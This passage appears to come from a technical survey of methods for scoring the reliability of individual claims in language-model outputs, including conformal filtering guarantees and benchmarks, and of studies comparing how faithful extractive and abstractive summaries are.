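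The experiment used 50 biography questions and 50 questions on other subjects, which Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini answered from memory. Each model's answers to each set contained between 1,049 and 1,780 claims, and a program labelled each claim by searching Google for evidence. Writing a new question and a new answer generally worked best, and using the original question directly worked worst. Using five questions per claim was nearly always better than using one, and averaging was the best way to combine their scores.

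The paper suggests that the fresh answer helps because it comes from the model's own distribution of answers to that question. This can't explain a gain with semantic entropy or other prompt-level scores, because they depend only on the question. Such a score is the same for the claim and the fresh answer, apart from chance differences between samples, so any consistent gain must come from checking that the fresh answer matches the claim.

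Even with these changes, the methods performed noticeably worse than on short trivia questions, where the best single method had a PRR of 0.78 for Llama and 0.77 for GPT-4o mini. Some of the drop may come from the extra steps, since a program has to extract the claims and write suitable questions before it can measure uncertainty. The methods did better on biographies than on the broader set of subjects.

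### Why question-based scoring gives mixed results

Question-based scoring did well in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* but badly in the experiment by Bouchard and colleagues. These results do not directly conflict, because the first paper compared ways of adapting short-answer methods, whereas Bouchard and colleagues compared question-based scoring with claim support, which checks each claim against whole samples. Question-based scoring could be the best of the adaptations and still be worse than claim support.

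Farquhar and colleagues, however, had reported better results with questions than Bouchard and colleagues did. One difference is that they used larger units, called "factoids", which can contain several claims. Very small claims often make poor questions.

Bouchard and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of turning a claim into a question with the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The obvious question, "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", has several correct answers because Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. A model that knows this may give a different profession each time, and the score will count that variation as uncertainty even though every answer is correct. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers, while "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one but the wording reveals it.

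The full sentence is easier to turn into a question because it lists all five professions, and "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has one complete answer. This fits the AUROC values on biographies, where questions about sentences did about as well as sentence support, at 0.65 to 0.69, while questions about claims did far worse than claim support. Questions with several correct answers also cause problems for semantic entropy, as with "name any noble gas", but here splitting the sentence into claims creates the ambiguity.

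Methods also differ in whether they compare the answers with the original claim. The formula that Bouchard and colleagues used compares the answers only with one another. Suppose a long text wrongly names Aldous Huxley as the author of *1984*, but the model answers "George Orwell" every time it is asked directly. The answers agree perfectly, so the wrong claim gets a confidence of 1. The matching check described above would catch this error.

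The number of questions may matter too, because Bouchard and colleagues wrote only one per claim. The studies also used different models, data and labels, so we cannot tell from them how much each difference contributed. But a program can address the problem in the Huxley example by comparing the answers with the claim, and the one in the Ryan example by asking about units large enough to have a unique answer.

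### SeSE and nested groups of claims

Two later methods are meant to improve on claim support by using more of the relations between claims. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same kind of network as the graph methods. GPT-5 mini extracts the claims from one low-temperature answer. It is then given a yes-or-no prompt, adapted from SelfCheckGPT, to check whether each of ten further samples supports each claim.

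An algorithm then sorts the claims and samples into nested groups. It looks for the grouping that gives the shortest description of a random walk along the network's links, as measured by structural entropy. A claim's uncertainty is the sum of the entropy at each step from the whole network, through the groups that contain the claim, down to the claim itself. Claims at the edge of the network are meant to score higher than claims at its well-connected centre.

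The long-text test used biographies and PopQA subjects, with 7,407 claims in all. About 28% of the claims by DeepSeek-V3.1 and 25% of those by Gemini 3 Flash were wrong. The AUROC values were:

| Model and question set | SeSE | Adapted semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, biographies | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, PopQA | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, biographies | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
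| Gemini 3 Flash, PopQA | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

SeSE did best in all four cases, but it was not compared with plain claim support or closeness, which need the same links between claims and samples. The results therefore do not show whether the nested groups add anything to a simple count of supporting samples. Bouchard and colleagues found that other graph measures added almost nothing to that count.

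### IUQ and invented life stories

The second method, *IUQ*, combines claim support with question-based scoring. It addresses a weakness of comparing long samples. A model tends to keep a text consistent with what it has already written, so samples that begin with the same false premise can support one another's false claims.

The paper's main example is Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Llama 3.3 wrote a biography of an Irish architect of that name, with an invented firm and invented awards, and all 11 of its claims were wrong. Three of the five samples described an architect, so the claim about Byrne's profession had a support of 0.60. But when the researchers asked for his profession in a separate session, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

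To measure this inconsistency, IUQ generates up to three questions about each claim and collects three answers to each question. The model then estimates how far the answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. For Byrne's profession, the three estimates were 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.83. The paper calls one minus this average the claim's "faithfulness", meaning agreement with the model's own answers, not with a source document.

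Each claim also inherits part of the contradiction found in earlier claims. With Kᵢ for the average contradiction of claim i, its penalty is

penalty(i) = Kᵢ + Kᵢ₋₁ × e^(−λ) + Kᵢ₋₂ × e^(−2λ) + …

The next claim in the Byrne biography had an average contradiction of 0.60. If λ is 1, its penalty is 0.60 + 0.83 × 0.37 = 0.91. The printed formula for the final uncertainty multiplies the claim's support by this penalty, which would give well-supported claims higher uncertainty. But the paper's text and the Byrne example show that contradictions are meant to lower the confidence that comes from support.

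The test covered six models, with 50 biographies and 50 subjects from LongFact, a set of questions on many topics. The table shows average AUROC values.

| Score | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |
| Closeness | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| Claim support | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Token entropy of the answers to the questions | 0.705 | 0.600 |
| Perplexity of the claim's own tokens (five models) | 0.620 | 0.552 |

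The answers to the questions were a poor guide by themselves, as in the experiment by Bouchard and colleagues. When IUQ combined them with claim support, it improved on claim support alone by 0.031 on biographies and 0.017 on LongFact. Differences of this size may not be very reliable, because each set has only 50 subjects and the claims within a text depend on one another.

Most of the improvement came from the contradictions in a claim's own answers. On the four models for which the paper reports this comparison, claim support had an average AUROC of 0.825 on biographies, and adding the contradictions raised it to 0.849. Spreading doubt from earlier claims to later ones, the method's most distinctive feature, raised it further to 0.856, which accounts for less than a quarter of the total gain.

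The paper also tested comparing the answers with later claims instead of earlier ones. This lowered the average AUROC on biographies from 0.864 to 0.846, which was still better than claim support. Some of the benefit therefore comes from asking the model again in any form, rather than from detecting an invented premise.

GPT-4o gained least on biographies, where IUQ reached 0.748, nearly the same as closeness at 0.749. Its answers contradicted its claims by only 7% on average, compared with about 30% for Qwen2, Gemma 3 and Mistral, leaving less inconsistency for the questions to reveal. IUQ also used about 47% more tokens than the graph method. If a model gives the same wrong answer in its long texts and in reply to the direct question, the extra check will miss the error.

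## Using claim scores to rate, filter or guarantee a text

A program that has scored every claim in a text can highlight the doubtful ones and let the reader decide whether to trust them. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, suggest reserving evidence searches and human review for claims with low confidence. A program can also delete these claims and rewrite what remains, or decline to answer if too little is left. Highlighting loses no content, but it only helps readers who check the highlighted claims. Deletion spares readers the checking but also removes some correct claims.

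### Removing claims

The program deletes every claim whose confidence score is at or below a threshold, and a language model joins the remaining claims into a new text. Suppose a text makes ten claims. The seven correct claims have confidence scores of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the three wrong claims have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Threshold | Correct claims kept | Correct claims lost | Wrong claims kept | Wrong claims removed |
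|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The higher threshold removes the last wrong claim but also another correct one. Bouchard and colleagues also lost correct claims when they improved accuracy by dropping claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used GPT-4 to split its own texts into claims, filter the claims and rewrite the texts. In one example, filtering removed a birth date, a birthplace and three supposed nominations for a literary award from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, but kept his career at The Globe and Mail. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the retained claims next to the new text because rewriting can introduce errors.

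The procedure also evaluates each claim separately, so in a chain of reasoning it may keep a correct step that depends on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this limitation.

### Choosing the threshold from labelled documents

Deciding whether 0.50 or 0.75 is the better threshold requires labelled examples. Mohri and Hashimoto choose the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses such examples to reach a stated probability of success, which here means that no retained claim is wrong.

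For each labelled document i, the program finds rᵢ, the highest confidence score of any wrong claim. Keeping only claims that score above rᵢ would leave that document free of errors. For the ten-claim text, rᵢ is 0.7. For a document without errors, it is 0. The program then sorts the values from n documents and, for an accepted failure rate α, takes the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

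With 99 labelled documents and a target of 90%, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest value.

This works because the value of a new document from the same source as the other 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. In 90 of those places, the value is no higher than the threshold, so the filter removes every wrong claim. The probability that it does so is therefore 90%, as long as no two values are tied.

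Suppose the 90th value is 0.82. The ten-claim text then keeps only the claims with scores of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9. This removes all its errors but also four of its seven correct claims, because the threshold has to be high enough to remove wrong claims that scored higher in other documents.

The confidence scores do not have to be probabilities. If every score were doubled, the threshold would double too and the filter would keep the same claims. The guarantee would hold even for random scores, but the filter would then have to remove far more correct claims. Scores that rank the claims better let it keep more of the correct ones.

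Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three collections, after labelling the claims by hand. Each claim's confidence score was the number of further samples, out of five, that contained it. For biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of texts without a wrong claim from about 25% to about 80%. For questions from Google searches, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, removing a tenth of the claims produced a similar gain.

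### What the guarantee leaves open

A 90% guarantee means that nine in ten filtered texts contain no wrong claim, not that 90% of the claims in each text are right. If the filter removes every claim from a text, that text still counts as a success.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) shows how much this matters. Rehman and Yeh filtered answers from Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, which could consult documents from up to three rounds of searching. The table gives the range over six combinations of model and question set.

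| | Without filtering | With a 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no unsupported claim (including empty answers) | 56% to 76% | 96% to 97% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 4% to 31% |
| Answers with any claim left | 100% | 10% to 51% |

An answer can fail only if it still contains a claim. In the combination where only 9.7% of answers still contained one, between 2.8% and 4.2% of all answers failed, so 29% to 43% of the non-empty answers contained an unsupported claim. This is hardly better than the 24% to 44% without filtering. In this case, the filter met its target mainly by deleting whole answers.

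The losses were so severe partly because each threshold came from only 30 labelled answers. For a 95% target, k is 31 × 0.95 rounded up to 30, so the threshold was the highest of the 30 values. A single false claim with a very high score could therefore determine how much the program deleted from every other answer. The score was also crude. It measured whether a retrieved document resembled both the question and the claim, and a false claim can closely resemble a relevant document.

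The probability is also an average over the labelled sets that someone might have collected. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 texts in half, for calibration and testing, the share of error-free texts had a standard deviation of about 0.09 across splits. With 99 labelled documents, the choice of documents alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.03 around a 90% target.

An average success rate can also hide lower rates for some kinds of prompt. If four in five prompts concern famous people and succeed 95% of the time, and the rest concern obscure people and succeed 70% of the time, the average is 90%. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that filtered texts were substantially less reliable for subjects that were probably rare in the model's training data. Their method can target the stated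 probability within each group of prompts, such as each medical topic. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also sets the guarantee separately for each group, but this requires enough labelled documents in every group.

Cherian and colleagues also reduced the amount of deleted text. On medical questions with a 90% target, a learned combination of four confidence scores kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% for the sample count that Mohri and Hashimoto used.

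They also let the target probability vary between prompts so that most texts keep at least 70% of their claims. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, the fixed 90% target removed nearly the whole answer. The adaptive method kept almost all of it but lowered the stated probability to 63%. Stating that probability is more honest than giving the answer unqualified, but more than a third of texts labelled 63% would still contain an error.

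### When new documents differ from the labelled ones

The argument about the 100 places assumes that the new document and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new topic, a different language model or a different way of splitting text into claims can break this assumption.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such changes in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* In one task close to summarisation, the model wrote a biography with the person's Wikipedia page in its prompt. They set thresholds on claims by GPT-4 and applied them to texts by the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free texts could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest for mathematics. Filtering with some scores that compared claims with the reference text kept the share above the target, but only by deleting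 many more correct claims, and it didn't do so consistently for other models.

In a second test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims with plausible false ones. The more they replaced, the further the share of error-free texts fell below the target. Adding enough false claims to the labelled documents restored the guarantee but left many more texts empty. This fix also requires knowing roughly how many false claims to expect. Ordinary thresholds have the same weakness. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, thresholds set on one set of questions often missed their target on another.

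A threshold chosen using labelled news summaries gives no guarantee for summaries of medical notes. Any mistakes in the labels also affect the guarantee. Rehman and Yeh had each model label the claims in its own answers, so their success rates measure agreement with that model's judgement.

### A guarantee against omission

Filtering protects readers from wrong claims, but a summary can also fail by leaving out something important. The extractive summary of the ferry news, for example, is entirely faithful but omits the sentence about three weeks of repairs, which a daily passenger would probably want to know about.

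Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025) apply conformal prediction to this problem in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*. A program scores the importance of each source sentence and keeps those that reach a threshold. The user chooses α and β, and the guarantee is

P(the summary keeps at least a share β of the important sentences) ≥ 1 − α

In an example with 99 labelled documents and α = 0.1, β is set to 1, so the summary must keep every important sentence. The program records the lowest score of any important sentence in each document, and the threshold is the 10th smallest of these 99 values. A new document's lowest important-sentence score can fall in 100 possible places among them. In 90 of those places it is at or above the threshold, so the summary keeps all the important sentences. The threshold comes from the low end of the list this time because the aim is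 to prevent omissions, whereas preventing errors requires a high threshold.

The experiments used 100 labelled documents from each collection, and the success rates matched the theory. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, importance scores by Gemini 2.5 Flash gave these results:

| Documents | Important sentences | Sentences removed |
|---|---|---|
| Company earnings calls | 10% | 37% |
| Customer service chats | 27% | 49% |
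| News articles | 10% | 26% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 81% | 14% |

An average earnings call had about 46 sentences. Only four or five were important, but the summary kept about 29. Even at that length, the target allowed one summary in five to miss more than a fifth of the important sentences.

Kuwahara and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini rewrite the extracted sentences more concisely. For earnings calls, the rewritten summaries met the recall requirement much more often than summaries of similar length that the model wrote directly from the source. The direct summaries met it in only 55% to 70% of cases. But the guarantee covers only the extracted sentences, because the rewriting can drop important content or introduce unfaithful statements.

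### Ranking claims and giving them probabilities

Readers can use a ranking to check the most doubtful claims first, but they need well-calibrated probabilities to decide whether to check at all, because they have to weigh the risk of an error against the effort of checking.

Platt scaling is a common way to turn a score s into a probability. It uses labelled claims to fit the constants a and b in

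p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

If a is positive, a higher score always gives a higher probability, so the order of the claims and the AUROC stay the same. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single constant, also preserves the order. Another method sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of correct claims in its bin. This can greatly reduce calibration error, but it creates ties. For example, scores of 0.62 and 0.68 may both become 0.80, and readers can then no longer tell which claim was more doubtful.

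Abbasli and colleagues found that the best-calibrated score can be poor at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. On GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions, their claim-level confidence had a calibration error of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for a temperature-scaled score based on the answer's probability. But the claim-level confidence had an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.77 for the temperature-scaled score.

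The claim-level score was poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Its calibration error for GPT-4o rose to 0.41, and its AUROC of 0.37 was worse than guessing. The score was high for false claims because the model was confident in them. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that such questions require outside evidence or active cross-examination of the model.

Other researchers train models to state their confidence as they write. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to match the stated confidence to the text's factual accuracy. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to attach a probability to each claim, so that a program can withhold the doubtful ones.

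### SALT: long outputs with exact answers

Most studies of claim scores rely on labels from another language model, which makes mistakes of its own. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) avoid this problem in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*. Their benchmark, SALT, consists of tasks with long outputs that have only one correct form, which a program can compute in advance. The main results cover six tasks with 1,748 prompts:

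| Task | What the model has to write | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The output of a Python function | 1,934 |
| First-order logic | The truth values that follow from given formulas | 8,410 |
| Matrix multiplication | The entries of the product | 863 |
| Kronecker product | Each entry of one matrix times each entry of another | 8,618 |
| DNA translation | The complementary letter for each letter of a sequence | 28,972 |
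| Words collection | All words of one category in a passage, in order | 6,000 |

An item, such as one matrix entry, is correct only if it exactly matches the expected item in the same position. Amit and colleagues tested scores based on token probabilities and scores based on the models' stated confidence, using 55 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The token-probability scores were clearly better for both ranking and calibration. The sum of the log-probabilities gave the best ranking. They did not test agreement between samples.

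Confidence scores ranked whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix, much better than single items. When only items within the same output were compared, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.70. A reader with a single text has to make this harder comparison. An AUROC pooled over many outputs can be high simply because the model is less confident on difficult prompts.

Claim scores may have beaten sentence scores on biographies, despite the weak results for single items, because they measured agreement between samples and because a factual claim carries much more content than a single number or DNA letter. The weak results may not apply to claims in a summary, but they do show that imperfect labels are not the only reason small errors are hard to find.

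Accuracy was lower later in the outputs, and errors tended to follow errors. When 15% of the preceding items were wrong, the next item was correct only about half the time. The marking exaggerates this pattern, because omitting one item shifts all later items out of position.

A controlled experiment on the DNA task removes that complication. Amit and colleagues changed some of the letters a model had written, kept the positions fixed and had the model write the next letter again. Turning correct letters into wrong ones lowered the chance of a correct next letter by 0.23 on average, while correcting wrong letters raised it by 0.12. The overall share of errors in the preceding output had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters. Accuracy also fell with length when the share of correct letters stayed the same, but 95% of that drop came within the first 67 letters.

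In the biographies GPT-4o wrote, by contrast, errors in the first sentence hardly affected the rest. The difference may be partly because the DNA experiment could corrupt a large share of what the model had written.

Amit and colleagues compared models trained to reason step by step with otherwise matching models. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 78% in relative terms but made the confidence ranking worse. The size of the loss is unclear. The main text gives a 23.3% drop in AUROC, while an appendix gives median drops of about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for ordinary models told to reason step by step, and 12% for reasoning models with the same instruction. Reasoning models were also better calibrated, but only because they were more accurate. The ranking may have worsened because reasoning corrects mistakes a model was already unsure about, so a larger share of the remaining errors are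 confident ones.

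## How faithful extractive and abstractive summaries are

An extractive summary can avoid many errors by copying whole sentences from the source instead of writing new ones. Each copied sentence keeps its names, numbers and verbs as the source had them, so an extractive summary of a news story about a ferry can't name the wrong operator or turn three weeks of repairs into two days. But copying also takes sentences out of context. A pronoun may lose the noun it referred to, a "but" may seem to contrast with a different statement, and the choice of sentences may itself mislead.

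Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, sorted these problems into five types and counted how often they occur. They assumed readers treat the copied sentences as one continuous text. Someone who reads them as separate quotations is less likely to connect them wrongly, so some of these errors depend on how a program displays the summary.

### Errors between copied sentences

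Their main example is a CNN article about Mount Everest. It opens by reporting that most climbers who try don't reach the summit, but they do leave thousands of pounds of trash. The next sentence begins with "That's why" and reports that a group from the Indian army plans to collect at least 4,000 kilograms of waste. Further down, the article mentions that more than 200 climbers have died trying to climb the peak.

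Summaries of this article by three extractive systems illustrate four of the types. The example of the fifth comes from an article about a steak-eating contest.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A pronoun, or a phrase such as "the man", refers to something different than in the source | The summary skips the trash, so "That's why" makes the climbers' failure the reason for the expedition |
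| Incomplete coreference | A pronoun or phrase has no clear antecedent | The summary opens with "That's why" and never gives the reason |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or sentence fragment connects to the wrong text | "More than 200 climbers have died" stands next to "to clean up the trash" |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking word or fragment lacks the text it needs | The summary opens with "But they do leave their trash" |
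| Other misleading information | The selection gives a wrong impression | Football players and wrestlers seem to have won the contest, which a 124-pound mother of four won easily |

Only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse produce a statement that the source does not entail. An opening "That's why" with no reason before it is confusing, but the source formally supports it. Zhang, Wan and Bansal still count such cases as unfaithful in a broad sense, because readers may fill in the missing information wrongly. If a text reports that Jack eats an orange and John eats an apple, the extracted sentence "He eats an apple" is faithful only for readers who take "he" to be John.

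### How often these errors occur

The study used 16 extractive systems to summarise each of 100 news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail collection, producing 1,600 summaries. Two annotators labelled every summary separately and then settled their differences over coreference and discourse. Misleading information is more a matter of opinion, so a summary counted as misleading only if both annotators marked it. At least one annotator marked 149 summaries as misleading, and both marked 79 of these.

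| Problem | Summaries | Share of 1,600 | Does the source entail the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | 63 | 3.9% | No |
| Incomplete coreference | 247 | 15.4% | Yes |
| Incorrect discourse | 18 | 1.1% | No |
| Incomplete discourse | 171 | 10.7% | Yes |
| Other misleading information | 79 | 4.9% | Yes |
| At least one problem | 484 | 30.3% | |

The share of summaries that the source does not entail is between 3.9% and 5.1%, much smaller than 30.3%. It is 3.9% (63 summaries) if all 18 summaries with incorrect discourse also have incorrect coreference, and 5.1% (63 + 18 = 81 summaries) if no summary has both problems.

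The system that copied the first three sentences of each article did best, with 5 problems in 100 summaries. The two worst were "oracles", which choose whatever text overlaps most with a human-written reference summary, so they can't be used on an article that doesn't have one yet. The oracle that picked sentence fragments had 104 problems and the one that picked whole sentences had 63, together making up 167 of the 578 problems in the study. The other 14 systems averaged 0.29 problems per summary, and the newest of them, Histruct+, did worse than several older ones.

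Opening sentences do well partly because their author wrote them to follow one another. News articles also put their main points first, unlike many other documents. In a small check outside news, Zhang, Wan and Bansal examined 23 oracle summaries of medical papers and found nine coreference or discourse problems.

### ExtEval and the detectors that missed these errors

Zhang, Wan and Bansal also built a detector for extractive summaries, called ExtEval. It adds up four checks:

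- **Incorrect coreference.** A program groups all mentions of the same person or thing, once in the article and once in the summary. The check gives 1 if a mention belongs to a different group in the summary.
- **Incomplete coreference.** The check gives 1 if a group in the summary starts with a pronoun or a phrase such as "the man" that was not the first mention in the article.
- **Discourse.** The check gives 1 if a linking word such as "but" has lost the neighbouring sentence it needs, or if a fragment has lost the one before it. It does not separate incorrect from incomplete discourse.
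- **Sentiment.** This is the difference between the average sentiment of the summary and that of the article, from 0 to 1.

For the summary that opens with "But they do leave their trash", the discourse check should give 1 for "but", and the incomplete coreference check should give 1 for "they". If the sentiment differs by 0.2, the total is 2.2.

The next table shows how each detector's score correlates with the number of problem types that the annotators found in a summary.

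| Detector | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ExtEval | 0.54 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 |
| QuestEval | 0.17 |
| FactCC | 0.11 |
| DAE | 0.05 |
| ROUGE-2 | −0.04 |

FactCC, DAE and QuestEval are designed to detect unfaithfulness in abstractive summaries. FactCC was trained on examples in which every source sentence was labeled faithful, and it scores a summary one sentence at a time. DAE checks the grammatical links between words within a sentence, which don't change when the sentence is copied. QuestEval compares answers to questions about the summary and the source, so it could in principle detect a change in what a pronoun means, but its correlation with incorrect coreference was only 0.09. BERTScore may do better because its embedding of a word also depends on the surrounding sentences.

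Detectors have similar trouble with rewritten text. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) tested three of them on human-labelled abstractive summaries, and all three generally did worst on discourse errors.

ExtEval's lead is probably overstated. Its lists of pronouns and linking words contain terms that are frequent in the same 1,600 summaries. The annotators also saw colour-coded output from the coreference program that ExtEval uses, so their labels and ExtEval may share some mistakes. On four extractive systems from a separate collection, ExtEval's correlation with expert ratings was 0.10, compared with 0.13 for BERTScore, although ExtEval's rank correlation was slightly higher (0.16 against 0.14).

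ExtEval can still help with repairs. It flagged 32 incorrect coreferences, and 28 of them were real, though the annotators had found more than twice as many. A simple program then replaced the faulty pronoun or phrase with the first mention from the article, which fixed 16 of the 28. Misleading selection is harder to catch. The best check for it, the sentiment comparison, had a correlation of only 0.14.

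### Error rates of older abstractive systems

Early abstractive systems made far more claims that the source does not entail. Maynez and colleagues had three people mark the unfaithful words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles from XSum. A summary counted as unfaithful only if all three marked at least one word in common.

| Summariser | Intrinsic errors | Extrinsic errors | Either kind |
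|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator network, which can copy words | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer pretrained as BERT | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The journalists' sentences look as unfaithful as the models' output because they were written as introductions to the articles, and they often contain a name or date that the rest of the article does not repeat. A system trained on such pairs learns to add details but has no reliable way to get them right. Over 90% of the models' extrinsic errors were false as well as unsupported. Allowing true additions raises the best system's share of acceptable summaries only from 26.9% to 34.7%. These rates describe systems trained on XSum and are weak evidence about current language models, which can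 summarise without such training.

Zhang, Wan and Bansal compare their 30.3% with two older figures for abstractive summaries, 30% and 42%. Neither is a like-for-like comparison.

The 30% figure comes from *Faithful to the Original* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2017), which measured it on a task where a system turns a single news sentence of about 31 words into a headline of about eight. Zhang, Wan and Bansal mistakenly cite it as a result for CNN/Daily Mail articles. In one example, the source sentence is about the postponed repatriation of a group of Bosnian Muslims, but the headline describes the people as "postponed". Every word of that headline appears in the source, so copying preserves the relation between a noun and its verb only if the system copies the whole clause.

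The 42% average comes from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), which itself gives 43%. Crowd workers labeled each sentence of the summaries that five abstractive systems produced from 250 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Three systems had errors in 23%, 26% and 27% of their summaries, and the other two in 62% and 74%. The researchers also counted pronouns without a clear antecedent and sentences too ungrammatical to understand as errors. Their definition is therefore broader than entailment, but it leaves out misleading selection.

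The figures are closer if we count only some of the extractive problems. Incorrect coreference, incorrect discourse and incomplete coreference together affect between 247 and 328 of the 1,600 extractive summaries, depending on how many summaries have more than one of these problems.

| What counts as an error | Extractive summaries | Abstractive summaries (FRANK) |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the source does not entail | 3.9% to 5.1% | No separate figure |
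| The same, plus references without a clear antecedent | 15.4% to 20.5% | 23% to 27% for the three best systems, 62% and 74% for the others |
| The same, plus incomplete discourse and misleading selection | 30.3% | No figure |

The middle row is the fairest comparison, and it shows only a small advantage over the three best abstractive systems. The comparison is still approximate because the annotators and articles differed, and the abstractive figures include ungrammatical sentences. One of those three systems, a pointer-generator network, also copied heavily, often entire sentences.

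### The trade-off between copying and faithfulness

Abstractive systems also differ in how much they copy from the source. *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors are more frequent in summary sentences that overlap less with the source. This makes progress hard to judge, since a new method can look more faithful simply because it copies more.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, therefore compare each method with a control that copies equally often. They measure copying by coverage, the share of a summary's words that come from the source. To build the controls, they sorted the training examples into four groups by the coverage of the human-written summary and trained a copy of BART on each group. Three people then judged whether each model's summaries of 200 articles were faithful. On the Gigaword headline data, the results were:

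| Control model | Coverage | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Trained on the most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |

Joining these four points gives a trade-off curve. The control models have no special means of avoiding errors, so the curve shows how much faithfulness comes from copying alone. A method improves what Ladhak and colleagues call effective faithfulness only if it lies above the curve.

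Loss truncation is a training method that drops examples the model finds very hard to predict, on the assumption that many of them are faulty. It reached a faithfulness of 87.2%, compared with 83.3% for a baseline trained on all the data, which looks like a gain of almost four points. But its coverage was 79.55%, compared with 76.12% for the baseline. On a straight line between the two most extractive controls, the expected faithfulness at that coverage is

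86.67 + (79.55 − 73.64) ÷ (86.94 − 73.64) × (89.17 − 86.67) = 87.8%

Loss truncation is 0.6 points below this value, so copying is enough to explain its apparent gain. The same calculation for other methods gives:

| Method | Coverage | Judged faithful | Control at the same coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
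| Training only on words that DAE accepts | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

The selector, Ladhak and colleagues' own method, takes one summary from each of the four control models, scores them with a trained detector and keeps the least extractive one that passes. Its summaries were slightly more faithful than the baseline's and copied much less. With 200 articles, chance can shift each percentage by about two points, so the small differences in the table could be noise, and even the selector's gain in faithfulness is uncertain.

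When human judgements replaced the detector in choosing among the four candidates, the chosen summaries were 98% faithful at a coverage of 63.6%. Nearly every article therefore had at least one faithful candidate, and the difficulty was in identifying it.

Coverage is only a rough measure of copying, because it ignores word order. The headline about the "postponed" Bosnian Muslims has 100% coverage.

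### Methods that make summaries more faithful

Picking the best of several candidate summaries can improve faithfulness. When Maynez and colleagues used an entailment model to choose among the outputs of their four systems, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. They also warned that a system could easily satisfy this criterion by copying the document's first sentence, which the document always entails.

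Another option is to favour the source's wording while the model writes. Iyer and Caragea (2026), in *BLooP*, list every pair of neighbouring tokens within the sentences of the source. At each step, their program raises the score of any token that would form a listed pair with the token before it:

new score(v) = score(v) + α, if the source contains the pair (previous token, v)

The model converts these scores into probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, α is 3, which multiplies a listed token's odds against unlisted tokens by e³, or about 20. Suppose a summary of the ferry news so far ends in "a", and the model gives "free" a probability of 0.6 and "bus" 0.4. The source contains "a bus" but not "a free", so the probability of "bus" rises to 0.4 × 20.1 ÷ (0.4 × 20.1 + 0.6) = 0.93.

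Pairs of words are a weak safeguard, though. "Engineers found a bus" consists entirely of pairs from the ferry news.

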